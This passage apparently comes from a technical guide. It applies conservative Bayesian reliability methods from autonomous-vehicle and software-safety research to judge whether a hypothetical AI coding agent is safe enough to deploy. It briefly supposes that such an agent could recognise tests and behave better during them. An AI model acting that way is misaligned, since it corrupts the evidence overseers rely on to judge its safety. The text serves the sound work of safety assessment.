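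Safety tests usually produce few failures or none, which is too little data to outweigh differences between priors, though many failures would soon do so. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) warn in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that with so few failures, a complete prior adds assumptions nobody has justified, and that the conclusion depends heavily on them.

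### Conservative Bayesian inference

In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs they can justify, then uses the lowest posterior confidence that any prior consistent with those beliefs would give. The worst-case bound in the previous section applies the same idea before any testing.

In the simplest version, the assessor justifies one belief, that the failure rate is at most ε with probability θ. Zhao and colleagues call ε the engineering goal, a target stricter than the threshold b. For the coding agent, b is 1 in 1,000 and ε could be 1 in 10,000.

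For any prior, the posterior confidence that the agent's failure rate is at most b is A / (A + B), where A is the probability that the rate is at most b and the agent passes all n tests, and B is the probability that the rate is above b and the agent passes them all. Confidence is lowest when A is as small and B as large as the stated belief allows.

- The probability θ has to lie between 0 and ε, so all of it counts towards A. It adds least to A if it lies exactly at ε, where an agent is least likely to pass. It then adds θ(1 − ε)^n.
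- The remaining 1 − θ has to lie above ε. Between ε and b it would add to A, so the worst case puts it above b, where it adds to B. It adds most just above b, because those agents are the most likely to pass. It then adds (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n.

The worst-case confidence is therefore

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n].

This prior allows only two agents, one that barely meets the engineering goal and one that is just bad enough to make the claim false. Of all the bad agents, the second is the hardest to detect.

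| Starting belief | Confidence after 1,000 passes | Passes needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | 63% | 2,994 |
| 10% that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000 | 21% | 5,710 |
| 50% that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000 | 71% | 3,270 |
| 90% that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000 | 96% | 830 |

The 1,000 passes multiply the odds by the same factor in each of the last three rows. This factor is the likelihood ratio, 0.9999^1,000 / 0.999^1,000, or about 2.46. Starting odds of 1 to 1 become 2.46 to 1, and starting odds of 9 to 1 become 22 to 1.

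The choice of ε matters less than the choice of θ, provided that ε is well below b. With θ at 50%, lowering ε from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 raises the result only from 71% to 73%. But testing can't support a threshold below ε, as with the bound in the previous section. With ε at 1 in 10,000, for example, no number of passes would support a threshold of 1 in 20,000.

### Autonomous vehicles

Researchers developed much of this for self-driving cars, where the required failure rates are so low that demonstrating them by testing alone is impractical. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. The US had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence, the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death,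 which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet.

Their 95% means that if the cars were more dangerous than human drivers, they would have at most a 5% chance of driving that far without a death. This is not a degree of belief, but the formula, n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − b), where C is the confidence level, gives almost the same answer as a uniform prior. For the coding agent, it gives 2,995 tests instead of 2,994.

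Zhao and colleagues repeated the calculation with conservative Bayesian inference. They set the engineering goal at a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the cars meet this goal needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that they are at least as safe as human drivers. An assessor who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million. Their formula also gives about 273 million for an assessor who starts at 50%, which is close to RAND's figure.

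The 90% had a basis, even though nobody could verify the machine-learning software that drives the car. Many designs include a simpler safety system that can stop the car, and engineers can check that system by conventional methods. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, suggest looking at similar systems that passed similar checks and finding the fraction that turned out to be free of safety faults. They would then reduce that fraction to allow for flaws in the data. The coding agent's sandbox resembles the simple safety system, but it can't stop the agent from submitting a harmful change that the agent has permission to submit.

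The 2020 study also covers updates to the car. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death and the assessor is 99% sure that the new version is no worse. The new version still needs about 19 million miles of its own. If the assessor is only 80% sure, the new version needs about 170 million. Under the same formula, with θ at 90%, confidence in the coding agent falls from 96% to 94.5% if the assessor is 99% sure that an update did no damage, and to 84% if the assessor is 90% sure. In the worst case, the clean record came from an excellent old version and the new one's failure rate is just above the threshold.

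### What a failure does to the worst case

A single failure can lower confidence far more here than it does with a uniform prior. When every test passes, confidence is lowest if a good agent's failure rate is ε. After a failure, it is lowest if that rate is close to zero, because such an agent would almost never have failed. If the assessor's belief allows a rate of exactly zero, the worst-case confidence falls to zero and no further testing can raise it.

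To avoid this, the assessor also has to justify a lower limit on the rate. Zhao and colleagues use one death in 10^15 miles for cars, on the grounds that a tyre or an engine can always fail on a motorway. Suppose the coding agent's assessor is sure that the rate is at least 1 in 100,000 and sets θ at 90%. One harmful action in 1,000 tasks then cuts confidence from 96% to 19%. Getting back to 95% takes about 5,400 tasks in total, compared with 830 without a failure. The choice of lower limit made no difference before the failure, but with a limit of one in a million, confidence would now fall to 2%.

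For self-driving cars, the choice of method changes the required mileage enough to matter to regulators. In one example from the 2020 study, 43 people have died and the manufacturer wants to show with 95% confidence that its cars are 20% safer than human drivers. It would need 5 to 6.4 billion miles of driving under classical statistics or the standard Bayesian priors, and 79 billion under conservative inference.

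The level of detail in the company's failure records also affects an assessor's confidence. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that decides whether a car should brake. The monitor can fail by braking needlessly or by not braking when it should. If the log records only that one failure occurred, an assessor with a lower limit on the total failure rate can eventually regain confidence through further failure-free operation. If the log also records which type of failure it was, the same assessor's confidence drops to zero permanently.

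This happens because a lower limit on the total failure rate leaves open the possibility that a good monitor fails only by braking needlessly. In that case, one missed hazard would show that the monitor is not good. A log that doesn't separate the types of failure hides this possibility, so an assessor who relies on it ends up too optimistic despite seeming cautious. An assessor can avoid the collapse in confidence by justifying a separate lower limit for each type of failure. The coding agent's log should therefore distinguish a bad code change from an action outside the sandbox, even though both count as harm.

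### Correlated tests

All of these calculations assume that the tests are independent. The company's 1,000 tasks might include 50 versions of the same bug, in which case, once the agent has passed the first, passing the other 49 adds much less evidence. Or the script that checks the results might not be able to detect a certain kind of damage, so the agent would appear to pass however often it caused that damage.

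Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, let the assessor doubt that tests are independent without having to assume they aren't. They use a model by Klotz with two parameters, the failure rate and the probability that a failure is followed by another. If the two are equal, the tests are independent. If the second is higher, failures come in clusters, and so do successes. If it is 1, every outcome repeats the one before, and the whole series gives no more evidence than a single test. A system with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would then have a 99.9% chance of passing a million tests in a row.

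Salako and Zhao applied this to a nuclear reactor's protection system, using three different priors and giving a 5% probability to positive correlation and 5% to negative correlation. At first, the results almost matched those for independent tests. As more tests passed without a failure, confidence assuming independent tests rose towards certainty, while the conservative figure rose more slowly, peaked and then fell towards zero. Positive correlation caused this difference, and negative correlation, where failures and successes tend to alternate, had no noticeable effect.

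*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the method to simpler prior beliefs, and that version fits the coding agent. Suppose θ is 90% and the assessor gives a 5% probability that the tests are positively correlated. Worst-case confidence after 1,000 passes is then 92% instead of 96%. It peaks at about 93%, short of 95%, after roughly 2,200 passes, then falls to 87% after 10,000 and 11% after 50,000.

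More passes can lower confidence because a long spotless record may mean the checking script is broken. An agent with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, as the assessor believed this one had, would almost certainly have done harm at least once in 50,000 tasks, so a broken script explains the record better. Confidence would not fall if the agent could be perfect, since perfection would also explain the record. Salako and Zhao think perfection is possible for simple reactor protection software, but nobody can justify much belief in a perfect coding agent.

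The effect can be very large. In one of the paper's examples, software passes 100,000 tests and the engineering goal is a failure rate of 1 in 100,000. Assuming independence, the assessor can be 99% confident that the failure rate is below 4.7 in 100,000. Allowing for correlation can raise that bound to 1 in 10.

A few failures among the successes can help, because they show that outcomes don't simply repeat. The company doesn't have to wait for the agent to fail. It can insert changes it knows are harmful and see whether the checking script catches them, which is a better use of a week than running another 10,000 tasks checked by the same script. But no test of the script can show whether the tests resemble the agent's real work.

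### From a failure rate to the next three months

The company may care less about the underlying failure rate than about getting through the next three months (about 2,000 tasks) without harm. Salako and Muhammad's 2025 paper shows how to calculate the lowest probability that a system will handle its next m uses without failure, given its record so far and the assessor's probabilities for any number of ranges of the failure rate. Earlier work had solved such problems one at a time. The paper's general solution shows that the worst case always puts all the probability for each range at a single point, and gives equations for finding those points.

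With the single belief used above, the chance that the next 2,000 tasks are all harmless after 1,000 passes is at least 61% if θ is 50% and at least 79% if θ is 90%. With θ at 90%, the chance that the first 100 are all harmless is at least 98.6%, so the company could start with 100 tasks and use the results to decide whether to continue. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) reports that Bishop and colleagues call this practice "confidence bootstrapping", argue that it is inevitable for autonomous vehicles, and offer a conservative Bayesian method for limiting the risk.

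Predicting the next 2,000 tasks requires a different worst-case prior from judging the threshold claim. With θ at 50%, the worst bad agent for this prediction has a failure rate of about 1 in 1,260. An agent much worse than that would probably have failed in the first 1,000 tasks, and a much better one would probably survive the next 2,000. But 1 in 1,260 is below the company's threshold, so every agent this prior allows would satisfy the claim. If the assessor reused it to judge the claim, confidence would come out at 100% instead of the correct worst case of 71%. Zhao and colleagues gave similar examples in 2020 to show that no prior is conservative for every purpose.

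Salako and Muhammad also measured how much a uniform prior assumes. They took three ranges of the failure rate, gave each the probability that a uniform prior gives it, and assumed nothing else about the prior. To be about 99% sure of 46 future successes, an assessor with the full uniform prior needs 4,602 successes and no failures. An assessor with only the three probabilities needs between 39,000 and 47,000 successes, depending on where the ranges begin and end. If there has been one failure, the first assessor needs 9,229 successes and the second needs between 52,000 and 63,000. The uniform prior's unjustified assumptions about how probability is spread within each range therefore reduce the number of tests needed by tens of thousands. As an assessor justifies probabilities for more and narrower ranges, the conservative answer approaches the ordinary Bayesian one.

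### Too pessimistic, or too optimistic about θ

Salako and Muhammad call it "misguided" to object that the method is too pessimistic. The objection is that nobody believes every bad agent has a failure rate just above 1 in 1,000, and that it seems unreasonable for one failure to reduce confidence to zero after thousands of successes. In their view, a result of zero shows that the assessor's evidence can't exclude a very unfavourable explanation, and the remedy is better evidence. Their 2026 paper adds that the assessor need not hold the worst-case prior, but someone with the same justified beliefs could, and would be entitled to the resulting doubts.

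This argument supports using the figure as a lower bound, but not as a best estimate. Rejecting a safe agent also does harm, perhaps by leaving security holes unpatched for longer, and a company can't properly weigh that risk against the risk of accepting an unsafe agent if it has only the worst case for one of them. Robust Bayesian analysis, a closely related field, calculates the highest posterior as well as the lowest. With θ at 50%, confidence after 1,000 passes could be anywhere from 71% to 100%, since all the agents above ε might still be below the threshold. A range that wide means the company's answer depends mostly on things it has not yet investigated.

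The opposite complaint, that the method isn't conservative enough, is more serious for AI. The method takes θ as given, though it is conservative about everything else. If θ is 90%, the assessor starts out nearly sure that the agent is ten times better than the company claims, and the 1,000 tests add only six percentage points of confidence. Someone who wanted a favourable result would argue for a high θ. For self-driving cars, engineers can at least help justify θ by verifying simple safety systems. Whether verification could do as much for a coding agent depends on what it covers. The test results can't justify θ, because the assessor would then be counting them twice.

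Salako and Muhammad recommend established methods for eliciting expert judgement, such as describing possible successes and failures and asking experts how surprised they would be by each. They don't expect these methods to produce a single correct θ. Where several values are defensible, they recommend repeating the calculation with each. Their 2025 paper suggests replacing the single value with a range. If the experts can agree only that θ is between 60% and 90%, the conservative figure after 1,000 passes is 79%.

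The company can also start with the confidence it wants and calculate the θ it needs. To be 95% confident after 1,000 passes, the assessor needs θ to be at least 89%. A reader can then judge whether anything known about the agent before the tests supports that figure. If it supports only 50%, another 2,270 clean tests would bring the confidence to 95%, as long as the tests are independent.

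## Weighing verification and cross-validation evidence

The company needs evidence other than its 1,000 clean tests to justify θ, the starting confidence that the agent takes a harmful action in no more than 1 in 10,000 tasks. That evidence could come from verification, which checks a system against a specification by proof or systematic analysis, or from cross-validation, which repeatedly fits a model on part of the data and tests it on the rest. The assessor has to decide how much either kind of evidence should change their confidence.

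### How much work the evidence did

A high posterior doesn't show that the evidence was any good. As Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, point out, the posterior may be high only because the prior was. They recommend confirmation measures, which compare belief before and after the evidence or compare the evidence's probability under rival claims. Three of them are named after the people who proposed them:

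- Keynes's measure, log [P(C | E) / P(C)], gives the proportional growth in confidence on a log scale.

- Eells's measure, P(C | E) − P(C), gives the growth in percentage points.

- Good's measure is the log likelihood ratio from the first section, log [P(E | C) / P(E | ¬C)].

The table shows all three for evidence that is nine times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. Logs are base 10.

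| Prior | Posterior | Keynes | Eells | Good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.3% | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 90% | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| 90% | 98.8% | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| 99% | 99.9% | 0.004 | 0.009 | 0.95 |

The highest posterior is in the bottom row, where the evidence barely changed the probability. In the top row, equally good evidence leaves the claim probably false. Keynes's measure is highest for the 1% prior and Eells's for the 50% prior, so the choice of measure can change where the evidence appears to have had the most effect. Good's measure is the same for every prior because it depends only on the evidence.

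Bloomfield and Rushby think the choice of measure rarely matters when evidence is strong, but they see value in asking assessors for more than one. Keynes's ratio also equals P(E | C) / P(E), which gives a way to check an assessor's figures. Suppose an assessor says a result raised their confidence in a claim from 50% to 90%, a factor of 1.8. If they also say the result had a 90% probability given the claim and 80% overall, the factor is 1.1, so at least one of their figures is wrong. In Bloomfield and Rushby's 2025 method, assessors who have accepted the evidence then report the posterior, multiplied by their confidence in the sideclaim.

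Evidence can count against a claim it appears to support. In an example of Good's, the claim is that all ravens are black, and there are two possible worlds. One has 100 black ravens and a million other birds. The other has 1,000 black ravens, one white raven and a million other birds. Someone picks a bird at random, and it is a black raven. Picking a black raven is about ten times as probable in the second world, where the claim is false.

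### What a second piece of evidence adds

Once an assessor has taken evidence E₁ into account, the effect of further evidence E₂ is

P(C | E₁, E₂) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C, E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁).

The formula follows from writing the joint probability of C, E₁ and E₂ in two ways. It shows that E₂ adds the most support for the claim when E₂ would be unlikely given E₁ alone but likely if the claim were also true. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that after a series of successful tests, an assessor should look for a different kind of evidence, such as analysis of the code without running it. Barrett and colleagues apply the same formula to a safety case about AI-assisted cyberattacks.

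In the first section's small network, where the tests had a 90% chance of resembling real work, a pass multiplied the odds by 5.5 and raised confidence from 50% to 85%. Passing a second batch of tests from the same source multiplies the odds by only 2.4 and raises confidence to 93%, because if the first batch was too easy, the second probably was too. Passing a different kind of check instead, with the same likelihood ratio and unrelated weaknesses, would multiply the odds by 5.5 again and raise confidence to 97%.

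### What verification proves and what it assumes

Suppose the company verifies the permissions that limit what the agent can do. Engineers list forbidden actions, such as deleting a live database, and describe mathematically how the agent's tools, the file system and the package server behave. A proof tool then checks whether any sequence of tool calls can end in a forbidden action. The agent's setup passes if the proof tool proves that none can.

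The proof is about the engineers' description. Applying it to the real agent requires several assumptions:

- Specification: the list includes every kind of harm that the permissions are supposed to prevent.
- Environment: the real tools and servers behave as described.
- Tool: the proof tool has no bug that lets a false proof through.

Even if all three hold, the agent can do harm with actions it is allowed to take, such as submitting code with a security hole.

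The assessor can treat a pass as evidence with a likelihood ratio. Suppose the check passes with probability 0.9 if the agent's rate of harmful action is at most 1 in 10,000, and with probability 0.1 if the rate is higher. The likelihood ratio is then 9, so a pass raises θ from 0.5 to 0.9. Under the conservative method of the previous section, 1,000 clean tests would then give 96% confidence in the company's claim, instead of 71%. A failed check would lower θ to 0.1, and the same tests would give only 21% confidence.

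The 0.1 chance that a worse agent passes is the figure most open to dispute, because it must cover every way such an agent could pass. A bug-free proof tool would rule out only one of those ways. If worse agents mostly do harm through permitted changes, they might pass half the time. The ratio would then be 1.8, and a pass would raise θ only to 64%.

Alternatively, the assessor can use verification to justify θ directly. If the assumptions guarantee a rate of at most 1 in 10,000, then θ is at least the assessor's confidence in the assumptions. This must be their confidence after the check has passed. Suppose they were 95% sure of the assumptions beforehand, and expected 40% of setups to pass if the assumptions held and all of them to pass otherwise. After a pass, they should be only 88% sure of the assumptions. Someone who verifies first and then writes down the original 95% has overlooked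 the evidence that a pass provides about the specification.

### Verifying neural networks

*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) uses evidence from building and verifying a network to justify a limited prior belief. It then applies conservative Bayesian inference to update that belief with data from the network's use.

One example uses robustness verification, which proves that no sufficiently small change to an input alters the network's answer. In this example, all possible inputs are points on a line, and each known input is surrounded by a neighbourhood in which the network's answer is proved to stay the same. If the neighbourhoods cover all but a fraction ε of the line, and real inputs are spread evenly along it, the network should misclassify at most a fraction ε of them. The assessor then sets θ to their confidence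 in the assumptions behind that bound, including that the proof tool is correct and that all inputs in a neighbourhood have the same true label. The network must also classify the central input correctly, since it could give the same wrong answer across a whole neighbourhood.

Zhao and colleagues left open how to find θ rigorously, and said every safety case has this problem in some form. They also had no general way to turn other work, such as careful data collection, into a number.

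Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, replaced the evenly covered line with small cells. The estimated failure rate is

λ = Σ Opᵢ × λᵢ,

where Opᵢ is the probability that a real input falls in cell i and λᵢ is the probability that the network misclassifies an input from that cell. An input region that nobody uses therefore adds nothing, however badly the network does there. Because λᵢ compares the network's answers with the cell's true label, a consistently wrong answer counts as an error. Where a formal proof covers only part of a cell, a cautious assessor can count the rest as misclassified.

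In a two-dimensional test problem with 62,500 cells, the plain average of the cells' error rates was 0.30%. Weighting each cell by how often inputs fell in it raised the average to 0.49%, because inputs were concentrated near the boundary between classes, where the classifier made most of its mistakes. Yet the classifier got 1.8% of its test data wrong. One possible reason for the gap is the rule for cells with no data, which takes the classifier's majority answer as the true label. A classifier that is consistently wrong in such a cell would be counted as making no errors there.

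The method also assumes that the dataset reflects actual use. Dong and colleagues say this assumption may fail because developers often collect similar amounts of data for every class, even when some classes are rare in practice. The number of cells also grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so for images the method can evaluate only a sample of the cells.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), again including Zhao, extended this line of work to language models in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*. Working from test results rather than proofs, they divide tasks into domains and subdomains, weight them by how often users need them, and use a set of priors instead of one. Results in Python can inform the estimate for C++, while law and coding are estimated separately. The method assumes that tasks are independent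 and that each starts in a fresh session. The researchers say that agents whose outcomes depend on earlier outcomes through memory or tools need a fundamentally different model. The company could partly address this by clearing the agent's memory after every maintenance task and counting the whole task as one trial. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, November 2026) extended the method to systems of several cooperating agents.

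### When tests and verification share a mistake

This doesn't settle how much verification adds to testing when both could be wrong for the same reason. In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) studied an argument that a system fails at most once in 1,000 demands. The argument has two "legs", one based on testing and one on verification.

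Littlewood and Wright's Bayesian network includes the system's failure rate, the verification and test results, and whether the specification and the oracle are correct. The oracle is whatever decides whether the system passed each test. A wrong specification makes a poor system more probable and may make a wrong oracle more probable. Littlewood and Wright pessimistically assume that a system always passes verification if the specification is wrong, and passes every test if the oracle is wrong.

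In Littlewood and Wright's most favourable example, either leg of the argument alone leaves a doubt of 12%, and both together leave 4.5%. Multiplying the two doubts, as if the legs were independent, would give 1.4%. Even the 4.5% depends on a strange assumption that the oracle is more likely to be wrong when the specification is right (62%) than when the specification is wrong (29%). Littlewood and Wright expect the opposite, that an error in one makes an error in the other more likely. If the association is equally large but in the expected direction, their formula gives a doubt of about 9%. In another of their examples, where the association is in the expected direction, adding verification to testing lowers doubt only from 7.4% to 6.2%.

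A favourable second leg can also barely change confidence in the claim, or lower it. The table shows this confidence for two more of the paper's examples.

| Evidence | 10,006 clean tests | 19,921 clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.01% | 59.125% |
| Tests only | 99.96% | 70.759% |
| Verification only | 96.59% | 67.018% |
| Both | 96.71% | 67.025% |

In the left-hand example, as with the black raven, an assessor who has seen the clean tests becomes less confident when the system also passes verification. The assessor believes that the system almost certainly has some fault, however small, and that verification against a correct specification would almost certainly find it. A pass therefore has about a 1% chance if the specification is right and is certain if it is wrong, so it raises the probability of a wrong specification from 0.04% to 3.7%. In this example, a wrong specification usually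 comes with a wrong oracle, which makes the clean tests nearly worthless as evidence.

In the right-hand example, nearly 20,000 clean tests add less than 0.01 percentage points to the confidence already gained from verification. With verification included, confidence is again lower than it would be from the tests alone.

Littlewood and Wright doubt that real experts would hold some of the beliefs in the left-hand example, such as near-certainty that the specification is correct. They leave open whether realistic beliefs could have the same effect. They also searched for a case where clean tests reduce confidence after a successful verification, and found none. They mainly warn people who put numbers into a network and accept the output that they could get results like these without noticing.

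For the coding agent, the check and the tests could easily share a blind spot. One engineer might write both the list of forbidden actions and the script that checks the tests, and forget slow corruption of data in both. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a blind spot that would let any agent pass both the check and the tests. If θ starts at 0.5, this lowers worst-case confidence after both from 96% to 91%. The company could reduce this risk by having someone else write the script, or by having the script compare the data with a backup instead of looking for listed kinds of damage.

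### Cross-validation and dependent folds

Cross-validation requires refitting a model, and the language model is too large for the company to refit. But suppose the agent's scaffold includes a small filter that blocks risky changes before the agent submits them. The company trains the filter on past changes that engineers have labelled harmful or harmless.

In ten-fold cross-validation, the company divides the past changes into ten parts. It trains a filter on nine of them, tests it on the tenth, and repeats this until every part has been the test set once. The average error estimates how well this training method works with 90% of the data. It doesn't directly test the final filter, which the company trains on all the data.

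The ten results are not ten independent experiments. Any two of the training sets share eight of their nine folds, and each test fold is part of the training data in the other nine rounds. An unusual batch of data can therefore shift all ten results together. If each result has variance σ² and any two have correlation ρ, the variance of the average of k results is

σ² × [1 + (k − 1)ρ] / k.

With ten folds and a correlation of 0.1 between their scores, the variance of the average score is 1.9 times what it would be if the scores were independent. The differences between fold scores can't be used to estimate the correlation, because a shift common to all the scores leaves the differences unchanged. Bengio and Grandvalet proved in 2004 that no estimator of this variance from a single round of k-fold cross-validation is unbiased for every distribution of data.

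Analysts therefore have to assume a value for ρ. Nadeau and Bengio proposed a correction in 2003 that amounts to using the fraction of data held out, which is 1/k. Corani and Benavoli later built it into a Bayesian test for comparing two classifiers, and the same formula works for one error rate. With an uninformative prior, the posterior for the true average is a Student t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, centred on the observed average. The square of its scale is

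s² × [1/k + ρ/(1 − ρ)],

where s is the standard deviation of the fold results.

Suppose the filter misses 4% of harmful changes on average, s is two percentage points, and the claim is that it misses fewer than 5%. If the folds were independent, the assessor could be 93% confident in the claim. With ρ at 0.1, that confidence falls to 85%. Assuming independence causes a larger error if the company reshuffles the same data and repeats the procedure ten times. Treating the 100 results as independent would give more than 99.99% confidence, while the corrected figure is about 92%.

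This approach doesn't suit very rare failures. If no fold contains a failure, s is zero and the formula gives complete certainty, however small the dataset is. For a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, the company should use the counting methods from the previous section.

### Random folds and held-out groups

Correcting for correlation doesn't widen the scope of the claim. If the company assigns changes to folds at random, changes from the same software project, or even fixes for the same bug, will end up in both training and test data. The result supports a claim about more changes like those in the dataset, but it provides little evidence about how the filter would perform on a new project.

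To investigate that, the company can hold out whole projects. Suppose its data come from 20 projects, and the filter misses 4% of harmful changes with random folds but 12% when the test project is new to it. The 4% applies to further work on the same projects, and the 12% to new projects of a similar kind. An assessor could also hold out task families, such as all database work, or whole sites. The grouping has to match how use will differ from the training data, so holding out Python projects one at a time doesn't test how the filter will perform on the company's first Rust project.

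Grouping also reduces the amount of evidence. If the filter performed well on all 20 held-out projects, and they were a random sample of the projects it might be used on, the uniform-prior formula would give 95% confidence only that it performs badly on fewer than 13% of such projects. Testing it on thousands of changes within those 20 projects would not improve that figure.

Tunctürk and colleagues show how much an estimated failure probability can depend on whether repeated runs are counted as independent. Their agents read official hazard statements for chemicals from saved web pages. The best agent made no mistakes in 90 runs, ten on each of nine chemicals. Treating the runs as independent, they estimated the agent's failure probability at between 0.05% and 3.6%, depending on the prior. Treating each chemical as one trial raised the range to 0.4–34%, and the evidence no longer separated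 the best agent from a majority vote of all three agents.

Borrowing information between groups can help when each has little data, but it adds assumptions. None of the three agents failed on chemicals with a single hazard statement, yet the upper estimates for those chemicals ranged from 7.6% to 13.7% because the model also used failures on chemicals with several statements.

### Models too large to retrain

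The company can test the one language model it has on tasks that played no part in making it, such as bugs reported after the model's training data ended or private projects that the model's developer never had. It should also hold out task families from anything it adjusts itself, including the model's instructions and the scaffold's settings. If it has fine-tuned the model or trained a filter, it can refit just that part for each fold.

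Testing on a held-out family of tasks has an advantage over ordinary cross-validation, since the company's claim is about one frozen agent and not about a way of training agents. But outsiders often can't tell what the training data contained. Tunctürk and colleagues told their agents not to use general chemical knowledge, but could not enforce this. The classifications are public, so some of the correct answers may have come from memory instead of the page. A held-out family also loses its value once the company uses the results to make improvements. If the company rewrites the agent's instructions after it fails on database tasks, the next test needs new database tasks.

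Training small models with some task families left out could show whether skill tends to carry over from one family to another. The results would be weak evidence about a much larger model, which may generalise differently.

### Checking one source against another

People also use "cross-validation" loosely, for comparing two sources of evidence. Tunctürk and colleagues used each agent's separate results to estimate that a majority vote of their three agents would fail 3.6% to 6.2% of the time. The voted answers gave 1.2% to 5.0%. The ranges overlap, but both came from the same runs, so Tunctürk and colleagues call the comparison a consistency check, not a prediction for held-out cases.

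Agreement between sources supports a claim only to the extent that the sources would probably have disagreed if the claim were false. Test results that match the staff's incident records are good evidence if the staff would have noticed harm that the tests missed. If the records come from the same checking script as the test results, the two would match whether or not the agent was safe.

### Counting evidence twice

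The formula for a second piece of evidence also shows why the same evidence should not be counted twice. If E₂ just repeats E₁, both probabilities on the right-hand side are 1, so confidence should not change. An assessor might mistakenly set θ at 0.9 because the permissions passed verification, then apply the likelihood ratio of 9 for the same pass. That would raise θ to 0.988 and confidence after the 1,000 tests to 99.5% instead of 96%, reducing the reported doubt by almost nine-tenths without any new evidence.

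The repetition is usually harder to spot. The starting θ of 0.5 might come from an expert who was impressed by the model's benchmark scores. If that benchmark includes some of the company's 1,000 test tasks, those tasks count once in the prior and again in the likelihood. The company should ask the expert what the 0.5 is based on, then either remove the shared tasks from the test count or have someone who hasn't seen the scores set the prior.

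## Setting priors for the argument itself

After the verification and the 1,000 clean tests, the assessor was 96% confident in the company's claim about the coding agent. The assessor reached that figure by assuming that the underlying argument was right, including that someone would notice any harm and that the agent behaves at work as it does in tests. The assessor therefore also needs a probability that the argument is right.

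This kind of prior differs from a prior on a failure rate because more data of the same kind won't correct it. Bloomfield and Rushby retell a well-known case from the Second World War, in which the US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its planes and had counted the bullet holes in those that came back. The fuselage had 1.73 holes per square foot and the engines 1.11, which seemed to favour armouring the fuselage. Abraham Wald recommended putting the armour where the holes were not, because planes with heavy engine damage had not come back. Counting holes in another thousand returning planes would have made the figures more precise, but would still have left out the planes that didn't return.

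Wald found a bad reasoning step. An argument can also fail because its list of hazards is incomplete or because the theory it rests on is wrong. The coding agent's case rests on the theory that behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in use. That theory would be wrong if the agent could recognise a test and behaved better during it. Conservative Bayesian inference does not account for any of these problems, because it is conservative only about the failure rate.

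### The risk if the argument is sound and the risk if it is not

A report that puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion gives the risk on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write X for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound", and recover the overall risk from

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A).

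Bloomfield and Rushby give a matching formula in their 2025 report, under the name "chain of confidence":

R = P_ok × R_ok + (1 − P_ok) × R_¬ok.

Here P_ok is confidence in the safety argument, R_ok is the risk if the argument is correct, and R_¬ok is the risk without it. Both formulas average the two risks, weighted by the probabilities that the argument is sound and that it is flawed. The earlier step from 95% confidence to a 5.1% chance of harm had the same form, with R_¬ok set to its maximum of 1.

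Suppose a report states a risk of 1 in a million. An assessor thinks there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and that the risk is 1 in 1,000 if it is. The overall risk is

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001099,

or about 11 in a million. Ten of the 11 come from the chance of a flaw. The table shows what happens when one of the figures changes and the risk if flawed stays at 1 in 1,000.

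| Stated risk | Chance of a flaw | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1% | 11 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1% | 10 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 2 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 10% | 101 in a million |

Making the stated risk a thousand times smaller barely lowers the total, while making a flaw ten times less likely cuts it by four-fifths. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives an extreme case, a talk at Oxford in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 1 in 10^40. With a figure that small, practically all of the risk is in the second term.

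The correction matters much less when the stated risk is substantial. Ord and colleagues say it might change 10% to 10.001%, a difference nobody would care about.

A flaw could also have made the estimate too high. Ord and colleagues accept this in general, but the true risk can be much further above a stated one in a billion than below it. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should take the report's one in a billion at face value, and a 10% chance that the right figure is one in a million. The average is still about one in 10 million, a hundred times the report's figure.

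The same averaging works for confidence. Suppose the coding agent's assessor thinks there is a 5% chance that the argument has a serious flaw the earlier calculations left out. If it does, the assessor's confidence returns to 50%, where it was before the verification and the tests. Otherwise it stays at 96%. Overall confidence is then 0.95 × 0.96 + 0.05 × 0.5, or about 94%. Multiplying 96% by 95% would give 91%, but that treats the claim as false whenever the argument is flawed, and a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. The 5% should exclude any flaw the assessor has already allowed for, such as a blind spot shared by the verification and the tests.

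### Errors of theory, model and calculation

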